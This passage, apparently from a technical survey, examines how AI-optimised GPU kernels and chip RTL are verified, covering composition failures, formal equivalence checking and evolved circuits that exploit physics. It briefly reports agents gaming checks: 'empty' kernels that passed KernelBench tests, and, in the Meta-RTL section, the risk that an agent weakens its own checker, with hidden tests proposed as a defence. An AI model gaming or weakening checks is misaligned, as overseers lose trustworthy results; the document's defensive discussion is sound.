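These audits examine kernels one at a time. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on composition because it measured what happens when an agent's kernels run together. It divided 47 neural networks into modules at four levels: basic operations, fused operations, whole layers and complete models. Higher-level modules call lower-level ones, as in the software that companies use to serve models.

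Five agents spent 6,900 agent-hours rewriting the lower three levels for 11 of these models. Each kernel was first tested with only production code beneath it, and passed if it was correct and no slower than the production version. Seventy-one of the agents' layers passed. Oliaro and colleagues then activated each agent's kernels together, so that its layers called its own lower-level kernels. Twenty-six of the 71 layers (37%) stopped giving correct results.

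Those 26 layers were unchanged, but each worked correctly on the production kernels and failed on the agent's, even though the agent's kernels had passed their own tests. Under the joining rule, either a lower-level kernel did not meet its contract or the layer relied on something the contract did not guarantee. Some of these failures could come from accumulated rounding or from a layer's dependence on a detail of the production code.

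When the agents instead wrote each level on top of their own finished lower levels, they produced 80 correct and faster layers, compared with the 45 that had survived. This approach is useful but gives up some modularity, because a layer written and tested on one set of kernels may fail when someone changes those kernels.

Fewer of the kernels worked in complete models. Oliaro and colleagues put both versions of each agent's kernels, those written independently and those written level by level, into all 11 models. Only 22 of these 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. They then removed the kernels that caused crashes or bad output and measured the speed of what remained. For the kernels written independently, the results were:

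| Agent | Layer speedup, tested alone | Models correct with all kernels | Models correct after removals | Speedup of those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97× | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98× |
| Claude Code | 4.74× | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09× |
| KDA | 3.05× | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13× |
| AKO | 6.48× | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15× |
| Codex | 2.92× | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96× |

The highest average speedup for any set of kernels was 6.6×, and the highest for complete models was 1.25×, which AKO reached with kernels written level by level.

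Crashes and compiler conflicts were bigger obstacles than numerical error at this stage. In 86% of the cases where Oliaro and colleagues could identify why a kernel had to be removed, it had crashed on a shape that the isolated test never produced or conflicted with the software that compiles the model. Some kernels, for example, had fixed a batch size that varies in real use. Other sets of kernels passed every individual check but still ruined the output. An image generator produced only texture, and another model returned NaNs.

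Judging a whole model also requires a tolerance, and Oliaro and colleagues chose theirs by measurement. Two correct runs of a language model can produce different text, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word, and the later words depend on it. They gave the production version and the candidate the same preceding text and compared only the next word each chose. They also ran the production version twice to measure how often the two runs differed, and gave full marks to a candidate that differed from it no more often than that. This tolerance limits the total error, however many kernels contributed to it.

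The speedups shrink for a simpler reason as well. If an operation takes a share *s* of the running time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the time saved is

s · (1 − 1/σ).

Making an operation 6.6 times as fast cuts total running time by only 8.5% if the operation took 10% of that time. Agarwal and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter language model spent 86% of its time in kernels they classed as already optimal, mainly matrix multiplication and attention, and 8.9% in operations they thought a generated kernel could improve. For a recommendation model, the improvable share was 58.2%. The 8.9% estimate for the language model would be too low if agents learn to beat the vendors' own kernels.

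KDA, which uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds planning and review stages, had the best overall score. Claude Code matched or beat it on isolated kernels at every level, so a benchmark of isolated kernels alone would have ranked Claude Code above KDA.

### A precision mismatch in Claude's token selection

Two layers can have mismatched precision even when no AI has rewritten the code. In August 2025, one such mismatch led to a fault in Anthropic's Claude models on Google's TPU chips, as Anthropic explained the next month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

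A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Claude's software then chooses among the most probable ones. The models computed these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, but the TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits, so XLA, the compiler, could save time by running some operations in 32 bits. A setting that allowed this was on by default. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore run at different precisions, and the software sometimes dropped that token.

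A simplified example shows how extra precision can do this. Suppose the most probable token has probability 0.2995, which rounds to about 0.2988 in bf16. One operation finds the maximum in 32 bits and gets 0.2995. Another keeps every token whose stored probability is at least the maximum, so it compares 0.2988 with 0.2995 and discards the most probable token.

Each of the two operations was at least as accurate as the source code required. But the program depended on both rounding the same way, so checking each one against a tolerance would not have revealed the problem.

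Anthropic had earlier added a workaround for the missing token. In August it deployed new code that dealt with the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault in XLA's approximate top-k operation. This operation is a fast way to find the most probable tokens, but it sometimes returned the wrong ones. According to InfoQ (2025), the fault affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic thought it had probably also affected some requests to two larger models. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation with higher precision and worked with the XLA team on a fix for the compiler.

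### Writing GPU instructions without a compiler

Some agents now replace the compiler itself. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, gave GPT-6 Astra kernels written in Triton and had it write PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, without using Triton's compiler. (Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeALM*, describe agents that built the software for a custom accelerator with no established compiler or predefined intermediate representation.)

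The contract fixes the array sizes, the GPU type and how other software launches the kernel. Under these conditions, the PTX program must match the Triton kernel's results within a tolerance for every permitted input. The system assembles each candidate, tests it on random inputs, measures its speed and sends the results back to the model for another attempt. Model use generally costs less than $1.50 for each simple kernel and about $5–12 for each harder one.

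The model's kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of carefully tuned Triton code. The largest gain was for BitDelta, which stores changes to a model's weights as single bits. The new kernel unpacks those bits directly into the form the tensor cores need, a step Triton's compiler does not perform. On one matrix multiplication, the older GPT-5.4 reached 73% of Triton's speed, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to match it.

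Costa and colleagues also checked whether the model was following the source code or reproducing familiar algorithms. They gave it a matrix multiplication that subtracts each product instead of adding it, and a kernel whose name referred to one function and whose comments specified another. In each case the model translated what the code actually did.

They then required a proof as well as a passed test. The proofs came from Volta, a verifier that runs every thread in a block symbolically, with formulas in place of numbers. It checks for deadlocks and for unsafe access to shared data, and compares the formulas for the output. But the original Volta does not support the newest GPU instructions, so the model had to avoid them:

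| Kernel | Speed relative to Triton, proved by the original Volta | Speed relative to Triton, tested only |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Matrix times vector | 1.15× | 1.15× |
| Matrix times matrix | 0.24× | 1.03× |
| FlashAttention | 0.78× | 1.37× |
| Convolution | 0.77× | 1.35× |

On the last three, insisting on a proof made the AI's code slower than the ordinary compiler's.

Costa and colleagues responded by extending Volta, which can now verify unrestricted versions of ten of their twelve common kernels and six of ten kernels from recent research. However, the four recent kernels it still can't verify include the three with the largest speedups. The extension also increased Volta's trusted base, the code that must be correct for its proofs to be reliable, from 42,000 lines to 60,000. An error in the description of any new instruction could let Volta approve a faulty kernel.

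Volta treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so that the order of a sum makes no difference. This is a problem when a kernel works with the underlying bits. If two floating-point numbers are positive, the larger one also has the larger bit pattern when the bits are read as integers. GPT-6 Astra used this fact, with an adjustment for negative numbers, to find the maximum of a set of floating-point numbers with a fast integer instruction. The trick is correct, but Volta can't prove that it is, because real numbers have no bit patterns.

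### RESOLVE: separating timing faults from wrong arithmetic

*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to model every new instruction. It uses testing to look for errors caused by a kernel's threads interfering with one another, and proof to check whether the kernel computes the right function.

Interference comes from missing synchronisation. Suppose one thread stores half of a sum and another reads it to finish the calculation. If the programmer forgot the instruction that makes the second thread wait, the answer is right only when the first thread happens to be quicker. It may be quicker in every test. RESOLVE works in three stages:

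1. It records which memory accesses could conflict, delays some of them and compares everything in memory, bit for bit, with a normal run. Any difference means that the result depends on timing, and RESOLVE rejects the kernel.
2. An agent rewrites the candidate and the reference with as little parallelism as possible. RESOLVE accepts a rewrite only if it gives exactly the same bits as the original kernel on every test. If the candidate and the reference already match bit for bit, it skips this stage and the next.
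3. Agents translate both simplified programs into Kuiper, a language for verified GPU code, and check by testing that the translations also give identical bits. They write a specification from the reference alone and prove that both programs meet it.

The proofs use a relation *x* ≈ *r*, which means that the floating-point number *x* stands for the real number *r*. Arithmetic preserves it:

if x ≈ r and y ≈ s, then x + y ≈ r + s.

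Suppose the candidate computes (*f* + *g*) + *h* and the reference computes *f* + (*g* + *h*). The bits of the two results may differ, so nobody could prove them equal. But if *f*, *g* and *h* stand for the reals *a*, *b* and *c*, both results stand for *a* + *b* + *c*, so the proof needs no tolerance.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write 100 kernels, all of which passed KernelBench's tests. RESOLVE found that two were empty. Another 15 matched their references bit for bit. The team took 14 of the rest through all three stages, and RESOLVE proved 11. Two used operations that Kuiper did not yet support. The last replaced an exponential with a polynomial approximation, which is a different function over the real numbers, so no proof was possible even though the kernel may be usable. The whole process took a median of 143 minutes per kernel, most of it spent on the specification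 and proof.

An agent planted synchronisation faults in these kernels to test the first stage, producing 143 faulty versions that ran. RESOLVE caught 92. Of the 51 faults it missed, three were in code that never executed, 28 never changed the final result, and 20 involved threads in the same warp, which RESOLVE's delays cannot separate.

RESOLVE's guarantee is weaker than a proof about the original kernel, because tests provide the links between that kernel, its simplified version and the Kuiper program. A rare input could break one of those links. The proof also ignores the size of rounding errors. For example, the variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. For 10,000 and 10,001, this gives

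100,010,000.5 − 100,010,000.25 = 0.25.

In 32-bit arithmetic, both large numbers round to 100,010,000, so the answer is 0. A kernel that used this formula would meet the same real-number specification as one that subtracted the average first and got 0.25. A test with a sensible tolerance would catch the error if it included such numbers, so numerical tests are still necessary even with a proof over the reals.

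RESOLVE also found faults in mega-kernels, which combine large parts of a model into a single kernel. LUCE runs all 24 layers of a small language model this way and had two clear bugs. In one, several blocks of threads used the same scratch memory because the address did not depend on the block. In the other, one block could reset a shared counter while others were still arriving at the point where all blocks had to wait.

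Whether two further cases, in FlashMoE and FastMoE, break the contract depends on what the contract is. Both systems send each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. When an expert is full, they drop tokens according to which threads arrived first, so the same input can give different results. The reference implementations that Vedadi Gargary and colleagues know of always drop the same tokens for a given input, but neither system's paper mentions the difference. Agents repaired all four faults. Three of the repairs changed the running time by less than 2%, but the fourth made FastMoE 10.5% slower.

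After its repair, FastMoE matched its reference bit for bit. FlashMoE did not, and RESOLVE could not prove it equivalent. FlashMoE chooses experts by finding the largest of several scores. Kuiper's relation can't be carried through that choice, because two scores representing nearly equal real numbers may come out in either order.

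## AI in chip design and the limits of equivalence checking

The circuits that run GPU kernels go through a similar cycle of rewriting and checking. Chip designers seldom need a numerical tolerance, because digital logic works with exact 0s and 1s. Proving that two circuits compute the same function is called equivalence checking. Chip companies use it more than any other kind of formal verification, because nobody can patch the gates of a finished chip.

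### From register-transfer code to layout

Engineers describe a digital chip in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, usually written in Verilog. Registers store bits and update together at each tick of a clock. The RTL defines the next value of every register as a function of the current inputs and register contents. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Other software then places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them.

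| Step | Result | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the design | RTL | Simulation, and proofs of selected properties |
| Synthesis | Netlist | Equivalence checking against the RTL |
| Placement and routing | Layout | Timing analysis, design-rule check, comparison of layout with netlist |

The design-rule check tests whether a factory can make the shapes in the layout. The last comparison extracts the circuit those shapes form and checks that it matches the netlist.

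Each check covers only its own step, so a layout can match its netlist while the netlist does the wrong thing. *CktFormalizer* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes circuits in a language embedded in Lean and converts them to SystemVerilog, a newer version of Verilog. On one benchmark, 97.1% of the designs that had passed RTL simulation also passed both layout checks, but only 27.9% passed a simulation of the gates after placement and routing. The rate was only slightly higher, at 33.3%, when the same model wrote SystemVerilog directly, so some of the failures may come from the benchmark's tests.

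### Combinational equivalence checking

The standard method compares two circuits one clock cycle at a time. The next value of register *i* is fᵢ(s, x) in the original circuit and gᵢ(s, x) in the revised circuit, where *s* is the contents of all the registers and *x* is the inputs.

1. Match each register in one circuit with a register in the other.
2. Prove that fᵢ(s, x) = gᵢ(s, x) for every pair of registers and every possible *s* and *x*. Do the same for the outputs.
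3. Check that matched registers start with the same values.

If the two circuits' registers agree at one tick and both circuits receive the same inputs, their outputs agree at that tick and their registers agree at the next. By induction, the circuits agree at every later tick. Necula's matching of program points uses the same kind of argument, with the registers here playing the role of the program points.

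In step 2, a solver looks for values that make the two functions differ. It would find none for (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) and x ∧ (y ∨ z), which agree for all eight combinations of inputs. Larger functions need extra steps. *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, by Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, describes the usual approach, which uses simulation to find internal signals that seem equal and then proves them equal, starting from the inputs. Between these proofs, it repeatedly tries to prove the outputs equal directly.

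Matching the circuits' registers keeps the problem manageable. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, note that the combinational problem is coNP-complete, while comparing circuits without matched registers is PSPACE-complete and probably much harder. One set of values is enough to expose a difference in the combinational problem, but without matched registers a difference may appear only after a very long sequence of inputs.

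### Changes that defeat the matching

Synthesis tools can move logic across the boundary between two blocks. In the EDAboard forum thread *want formality run and keep boundary optimization turned on in synthesis*, an engineer reported that the equivalence check failed on a group of 32 registers. The netlist had an extra inverter in front of a failing register, and the engineer concluded that the tool had moved it in from outside the block. Such a register would store the opposite of the value in the RTL, even if the chip as a whole still worked. The check passed once the engineer turned boundary optimisation off.

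Retiming moves the registers themselves. Suppose registers *a* and *b* store the inputs *x* and *y*, and the output is *a* ∧ *b*. The tool can move the AND gate in front of the registers, so that a single register *c* stores *x* ∧ *y*. This saves a register and may shorten the slowest path. But *a* and *b* now have no partners, and the checker needs the equation

c = a ∧ b.

The equation stays true because the next value of *c* is *x* ∧ *y*, and the next values of *a* and *b* are *x* and *y*. If retiming is the only change, a checker can reconstruct such equations quickly. Seufert and Scholl show that even mild rewriting of the gates after retiming can defeat a standard method of realigning the registers.

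Starting values can also rule out a retiming. If two registers store the same signal but start at 0 and 1, no single register can replace both, since it would have to start at both values.

A *don't-care* is a case where the circuit's result does not matter, either because the case never occurs or because nothing reads the result. Synthesis tools use don't-cares to simplify circuits, much as compilers use undefined behaviour to optimise code. The simplified circuit differs from the original in those cases, so a checker that doesn't exclude them will report an error.

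Designers accept these difficulties because the savings can be large. Mishchenko, Case and colleagues (2008) tested synthesis that changes registers as well as gates. Across 50 industrial designs, it reduced the number of registers by 32% and the area by 15% on average, without making the circuits slower.

### A block that is right only in its present surroundings

Suppose a block receives two bits, *a* and *b*, and returns the last bit of their sum, which is *a* XOR *b*. In the present chip, the bits come from an arbiter, a circuit that grants only one of two requests at a time:

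```
a = r1
b = r2 AND NOT r1
```

The arbiter never sets both bits to 1, so an optimiser can replace the XOR gate with an OR gate, which is smaller.

| a | b | Original (XOR) | Simplified (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An equivalence checker finds the difference in the last row if it examines the block alone, but not if it examines the block and the arbiter together, because both versions then give *r1* OR *r2* for all four combinations of requests. If an engineer later reuses the simplified block in a chip whose arbiter can grant two requests at once, the block returns 1 for the last bit of 1 + 1, which should be 0.

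This is the hardware version of the caller that dropped its odd branch. A synthesis tool puts the OR gate in the netlist and leaves the RTL alone, so anyone who reuses the RTL still gets the XOR. But an AI agent that rewrites the RTL puts the OR in the source code, where the next engineer may copy it without knowing that it depends on the arbiter. The agent could avoid this by adding a rule to the block's contract that *a* and *b* are never both 1, which tools can then check wherever someone uses the block.

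### Industrial remedies

The simplest remedy is to forbid the troublesome optimisations. Intel's *AN 738* (2017), a guide for designers using its programmable chips, warns that for formal verification they must turn off retiming and preserve block boundaries, which can make the design slower. Some companies let engineers make such changes only by hand in the RTL, so that the registers in the netlist always match those in the RTL.

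Flattening removes the boundaries before the check and treats several blocks, or the whole chip, as one circuit. It accepts the OR gate above, and it would accept an inverter moved between blocks. But the check has to handle a larger circuit, and the result covers only this combination of blocks, so it has to run again if someone replaces the arbiter.

Flattening also fails when the don't-care depends on the circuit's history. Suppose *a* and *b* come from two registers that start at 1 and 0 and swap values at every tick, so they are never both 1. The combinational check covers every combination of register values, including two 1s, and therefore rejects the OR gate even in the flattened design.

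Sequential equivalence checking considers only the register contents that the circuit can actually reach. The checker looks for an invariant, here "the registers are not both 1", and proves three things about it:

- It is true at the start.
- If it is true at one tick, it is true at the next. Swapping two values cannot turn one 1 into two.
- Whenever it is true, the two circuits give the same output.

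The hard part is finding an invariant. Van Eijk proposed looking for signals in the two circuits that always have equal values, which avoids exploring every reachable state. Some retimed circuits have too few of these signals, so Seufert and Scholl add signals that exist in neither circuit. For some changes, a combinational check is enough. Savoj, Berthelot and colleagues prove conditions for this in *Combinational Techniques for Sequential Equivalence Checking*, and these conditions cover many changes that switch off a register's clock to save power.

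A tool's limits can narrow what "equivalent" means. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written RTL, uses open-source tools whose inductive proofs are limited to a depth of 30 cycles, and it assumes both designs start from comparable reset states.

### Records passed from synthesis to the checker

A synthesis tool can record which registers it moved, so that the equivalence checker doesn't have to work this out. In *Recording Synthesis History for Sequential Verification*, Mishchenko and Brayton (2008) argue that keeping synthesis and verification separate risks making verification intractable, and that strong optimisations go unused because they are hard to verify. They propose a format for recording the changes made during synthesis. Commercial tools now pass such records to the checker too. One patent, *Providing guidance to an equivalence checker when a design contains retimed registers*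 (2020), describes codes that specify how the checker should connect the set and clear inputs of moved registers.

If the checker treats the record as a hint and proves each statement, a wrong record can only waste time or make the proof fail. If it accepts the record as fact, a single bug in the synthesis tool can produce both a faulty circuit and a false statement that makes the checker pass it. In the example above, a checker that accepted a record stating that *a* and *b* are never both 1 would pass the OR gate in any chip, including the one where the gate gives wrong answers.

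Checkers do reject some records. In a forum thread titled *how to do formal verification on a retiming netlist and rtl*, a user called irun2 retimed a simple 16-bit multiplier and passed the synthesis tool's record to the checker. The checker rejected a retiming command in the record, and verification failed. Rejection is the safe outcome, but it leaves an engineer unable to verify a design that may well be correct. irun2 had already decided to ignore some unmatched points because they seemed to come from an added clock input, and that judgement becomes part of the trusted base.

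Seufert and Scholl raise the related concern that a well-known academic checker, part of the synthesis system ABC, retimes both circuits before comparing them, without certifying that step. Their own checker produces a certificate for the original pair of circuits, which an independent program can verify. On retimed and rewritten circuits, it did far better than rIC3, a general-purpose tool that has won two recent hardware-verification competitions, and was competitive with ABC's uncertified checker.

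### PrefixRL's adders and AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit

Nvidia's PrefixRL (2021) used reinforcement learning to design adders, and its search could produce only correct ones. The slow part of addition is working out the carries. For each group of bits, let *g* be 1 if the group produces a carry by itself, and let *p* be 1 if it passes on a carry from below. Two neighbouring groups combine as follows, with the higher group first:

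(g₂, p₂) ∘ (g₁, p₁) = (g₂ ∨ (p₂ ∧ g₁), p₂ ∧ p₁).

The operation is associative, so the grouping doesn't affect the answer. A circuit can combine four bits one after another, which takes three steps, or combine them in pairs, which takes two. For 64 bits, the number of possible arrangements is enormous, and they differ in speed and size.

PrefixRL's agent added and removed combining steps, and its software allowed only arrangements that compute every carry. The best 64-bit adders took up to 30% less area than earlier designs of the same speed. Nvidia reported that its Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed this way. But PrefixRL can't find an adder that works on some other principle.

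In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its code-rewriting system, had removed unnecessary bits from the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips. TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct, and Google planned to use it in a coming chip. The gain was modest, since synthesis tools later made the same improvement independently. A bit is unnecessary if it never changes or if nothing reads it, and either fact can depend on a neighbouring block. In its account, DeepMind did not state whether this change relied on a neighbouring block.

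### Agents that rewrite register-transfer code

Several systems from 2026 let language models change RTL freely and then check the result. Some of them aim to save power through clock gating, which stops the clock of a register that doesn't need to update. The following lines show an ordinary register and two versions with clock gating:

```
q <= d                  (original)
if (q != d)  q <= d     (update only if the value changes)
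if (valid)   q <= d     (update only if d is meaningful)
```

If the register loads only when `q != d`, it always ends up containing `d`, as in the original, so a combinational check will pass. If it loads only when `valid` is true, it sometimes keeps an old value where the original would have stored a meaningless one. This is correct only if nothing uses `q` at those times, and whether anything does may depend on another block.

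*AUTOGATE* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies clock gating to large designs. Its system, AutoGate, records how each register behaves while the chip runs a real workload, and groups registers that stay unchanged at the same times. Agents then rewrite one module at a time, starting with the smallest. Each rewrite must pass simulation, a commercial equivalence checker and a timing check, and AutoGate checks the design again after merging the modules into the block that contains them. If the equivalence check on each module makes no assumptions about the module's inputs, the joining rule covers the result.

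The savings shrink as designs become larger and better tuned. AutoGate cut dynamic power, the power used by switching, by 49.3% on six small designs. The reductions were 19.3% on NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator, and 8.0% on BlackParrot, a processor. On two commercial designs that engineers had already optimised heavily, the best averages were 6.9% and 0.45%.

Equivalence checking does not guarantee those savings, because it checks a design's function and not its power use. When AutoGate tuned the first commercial design for a single workload, power fell on nine of 13 workloads but rose on the other four, by 10.7% in the worst case. Tuning for two different workloads reduced power on 12 of the 13.

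Chang, Kim and Shin (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating*, give each of four agents one clock-gating technique. Every submission has to pass sequential equivalence checking against the original RTL before the system measures its power. The agents cut power by an average of 23.6% across five designs, compared with 4.1% for a commercial tool. All their final designs were equivalent to the originals, but the checker could not verify some of the commercial tool's rewrites, which therefore didn't count. The agents beat the tool even though their designs had to be proved equivalent, whereas the GPU kernels became slower than ordinary compiled code when they had to be provable. Runs took up to 84 minutes, mostly because of equivalence checking and synthesis.

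ARES (Cuyckens, Jivanescu et al., 2026) reduced the product of area, power and delay on three previously unseen designs by 22–28% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 18–34% with GPT-5.5. ARES proves that the RTL of each new version is equivalent to the original design, but it relies on 10,000 random inputs to check the gates synthesised from that RTL.

One of its tests used a tolerance instead of a proof. Claude had drafted a multiply-and-add unit for low-precision numbers, and ARES could change the unit's rounding as long as every result on 100,000 random blocks in each number format stayed within 0.1% of a precise calculation. ARES closed 91% of the gap between the draft and a version optimised by hand. The difficulties with combining approximate GPU kernels also apply to a unit like this.

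Some agents make changes that make register matching impossible. *Meta-RTL* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improved a controller by changing the bit patterns that represent its states. The registers then hold different values from the original's, so only a sequential check can compare the two designs. One resulting version was faster than the original and had 8.2% less area.

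In Meta-RTL, a second model rewrites the program that guides the search, including how it chooses which candidates to keep. The checker runs in a separate environment that neither model can change, because otherwise the easiest way to improve results might be to weaken the check. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns of this kind of reward hacking and suggests hiding some equivalence checks and random tests until the final scoring. Hiding matters most for the tests, because an equivalence proof covers every input and an agent gains little from seeing its result.

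| System | Reported gain | Check on the rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGate | 49.3% less dynamic power on small designs, 8.0–19.3% on large open-source ones | Commercial equivalence checker for each module, then a further check after merging |
| The four clock-gating agents | 23.6% less power | Sequential equivalence checking |
| ARES | 18–34% lower product of area, power and delay | Sequential equivalence checking for RTL, random inputs for gates |
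| Meta-RTL | 12.6% less total area than an earlier agent, Dr. RTL, on ten unseen designs | Sequential equivalence checking in a separate environment |
| CktFormalizer | Up to 58.6% less area | Simulation |

CktFormalizer can also prove circuits equivalent in Lean, but its area savings come from a separate experiment that used simulation. In the proof experiment, the agent wrote 30 circuits with specifications and completed proofs for 19, or 16 when it had to write each proof without step-by-step feedback. The proofs cover only the circuits in Lean. Nobody has proved that converting them to SystemVerilog preserves their behaviour, so the conversion must be trusted.

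It is unclear how often current models propose incorrect RTL, which matters wherever the check is weaker than a proof. Rejection rates are hard to find. Cuyckens and colleagues note that even a productive run rejects most of its candidates, but they give no figure, and many of the rejected candidates are correct circuits that bring no improvement. The 11 unfinished Lean proofs don't give an error rate either, since some of those circuits may be correct.

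### AI placement and the record of silicon bugs

Much of the publicity about AI in chip design concerns placement, which is a different problem. A placement program decides where the gates and larger blocks go and leaves the logic alone. A poor placement can make a chip slow or impossible to wire, but timing analysis and the layout checks are designed to catch such faults. Tschand and colleagues report that reinforcement learning has sometimes matched or beaten experienced designers at layout, though researchers still dispute whether the results can be reproduced. That dispute is about the quality of the layouts, not about whether the chips compute the right answers. (Ordinary tools often resize or restructure gates after placement, and those changes do need another equivalence check.)

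Nobody seems to have publicly traced a logic bug in a finished chip to an AI optimiser, but this is only weak evidence that the checks work. Chip companies seldom publish the causes of their bugs, and an engineer who found one might not know that an AI system had written the faulty line. PrefixRL's adders have been in products since 2022, but the method used to design them rules out incorrect arrangements. The agents that rewrite RTL freely date from 2026, and a chip usually takes a year or more to go from RTL to finished silicon, so few of their rewrites are likely to be in use yet.

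## Physical effects that the lowest verified model omits

Equivalence checking treats every logic gate as a device that outputs exactly 0 or 1, and every proof about a computer rests on some such model. A chain of refinement proofs can establish

Beh(gates) ⊆ Beh(RTL) ⊆ Beh(specification),

but people use the chip, so they also need

Beh(chip) ⊆ Beh(gates).

Nobody can prove that a chip matches its gate model, because a chip is a physical object and not a formula. Engineers support this assumption with measurements, design rules and safety margins. An optimiser that tests each candidate on a real chip may bypass those rules, because it selects for the chip's actual behaviour, including any effects the gate model omits.

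### Thompson's evolved tone detector

The classic demonstration is *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), in which an evolutionary algorithm designed a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections users can change by loading new settings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

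The task would be trivial with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor external timing components. Each cell responds in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasts 100,000 or 1,000,000 nanoseconds, and many people thought the task impossible.

The algorithm could use a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 array of cells. Each cell connected only to its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of all 100 cells.

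1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the chip and play five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order.
3. Score the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
4. Keep the best string unchanged. Produce the other 49 by recombining strings, with a preference for high scorers, and changing two or three bits in each.
5. Repeat from step 2.

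Step 3 measures voltages rather than bits. Thompson's earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above the threshold for a logical 1, had failed.

After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. The run took two to three weeks.

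To find which cells mattered, Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as possible at constant values without harming the circuit. By Thompson's count, the circuit needed only 32 cells. But fixing certain cells made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely, even though no wired path led from their outputs to the circuit's output. Thompson suggested that these cells might act through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

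Later analysis explained part of the mechanism. The unconnected cells lie beside wires whose exact delays matter, and probably alter those delays slightly. How the circuit measures pulse length is less clear. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, all the logic settles and does not change again until the pulse ends. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output depends on how long the pulse lasted. Something other than the logic values must record the pulse's length, perhaps charge slowly building up or draining in an unintended capacitance. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour.

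The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that occurred during the run. At 43 °C its output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped out briefly, and at 23.5 °C its output for the 1 kHz tone had brief pulses. When Thompson loaded the circuit into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

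Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, tested newer FPGAs. They first loaded a hand-designed oscillator, also without a clock, onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency varied by about 6%, from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and moved it to three others. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output died. This was only one evolved circuit, but the comparison suggests that the fragility came more from the search than from the lack of a clock. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports evolving the tone detector itself again on a modern chip.

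### An oscillator that received radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a similar search using ten transistors joined by programmable switches. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors, which usually set the timing. Ten of 20 runs succeeded. Oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

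Some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement for the circuits to score well. The circuits used the printed circuit board's tracks as an aerial. These tracks were connected to a switch that was open and supposedly inactive.

Other circuits in these experiments depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because it gave them a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%.

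The radio scored well because of a weakness in the score that a longer measurement might have exposed. Thompson's circuit did what the score was meant to reward, but it was tested on only one chip at around one temperature, and an engineer would want a circuit that works on every chip of that type.

A search in a digital simulator would find neither design. Changing an unconnected cell has no effect in the simulator, so the search would not favour the settings that helped on the real chip. A simulated circuit whose logic values have stopped changing has no charge left to measure time with, and the simulator does not model radio waves. Bird and Layzell point out that whoever writes a simulation decides in advance which influences it includes. Adding more physics may not be enough. Their simulation of the successful oscillators included all the unintended capacitance they expected, and it still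 failed to oscillate.

Designs found in a digital simulator should transfer between chips much better, because ordinary digital design makes the gate model nearly true. Such circuits read signals only after they have settled, usually at the next clock tick. Thompson deliberately removed that restriction to let evolution use the silicon more efficiently.

Most AI optimisers still work under the restriction. Agents that rewrite RTL pass their designs to synthesis tools and timing analysis, so they have little chance to exploit stray capacitance. Agents that write GPU code, however, test and time it on real chips. The instruction set hides voltages from these agents but still exposes the order in which threads happen to finish. A kernel that passes its tests despite missing synchronisation relies on accidental physical behaviour, much as the tone detector did.

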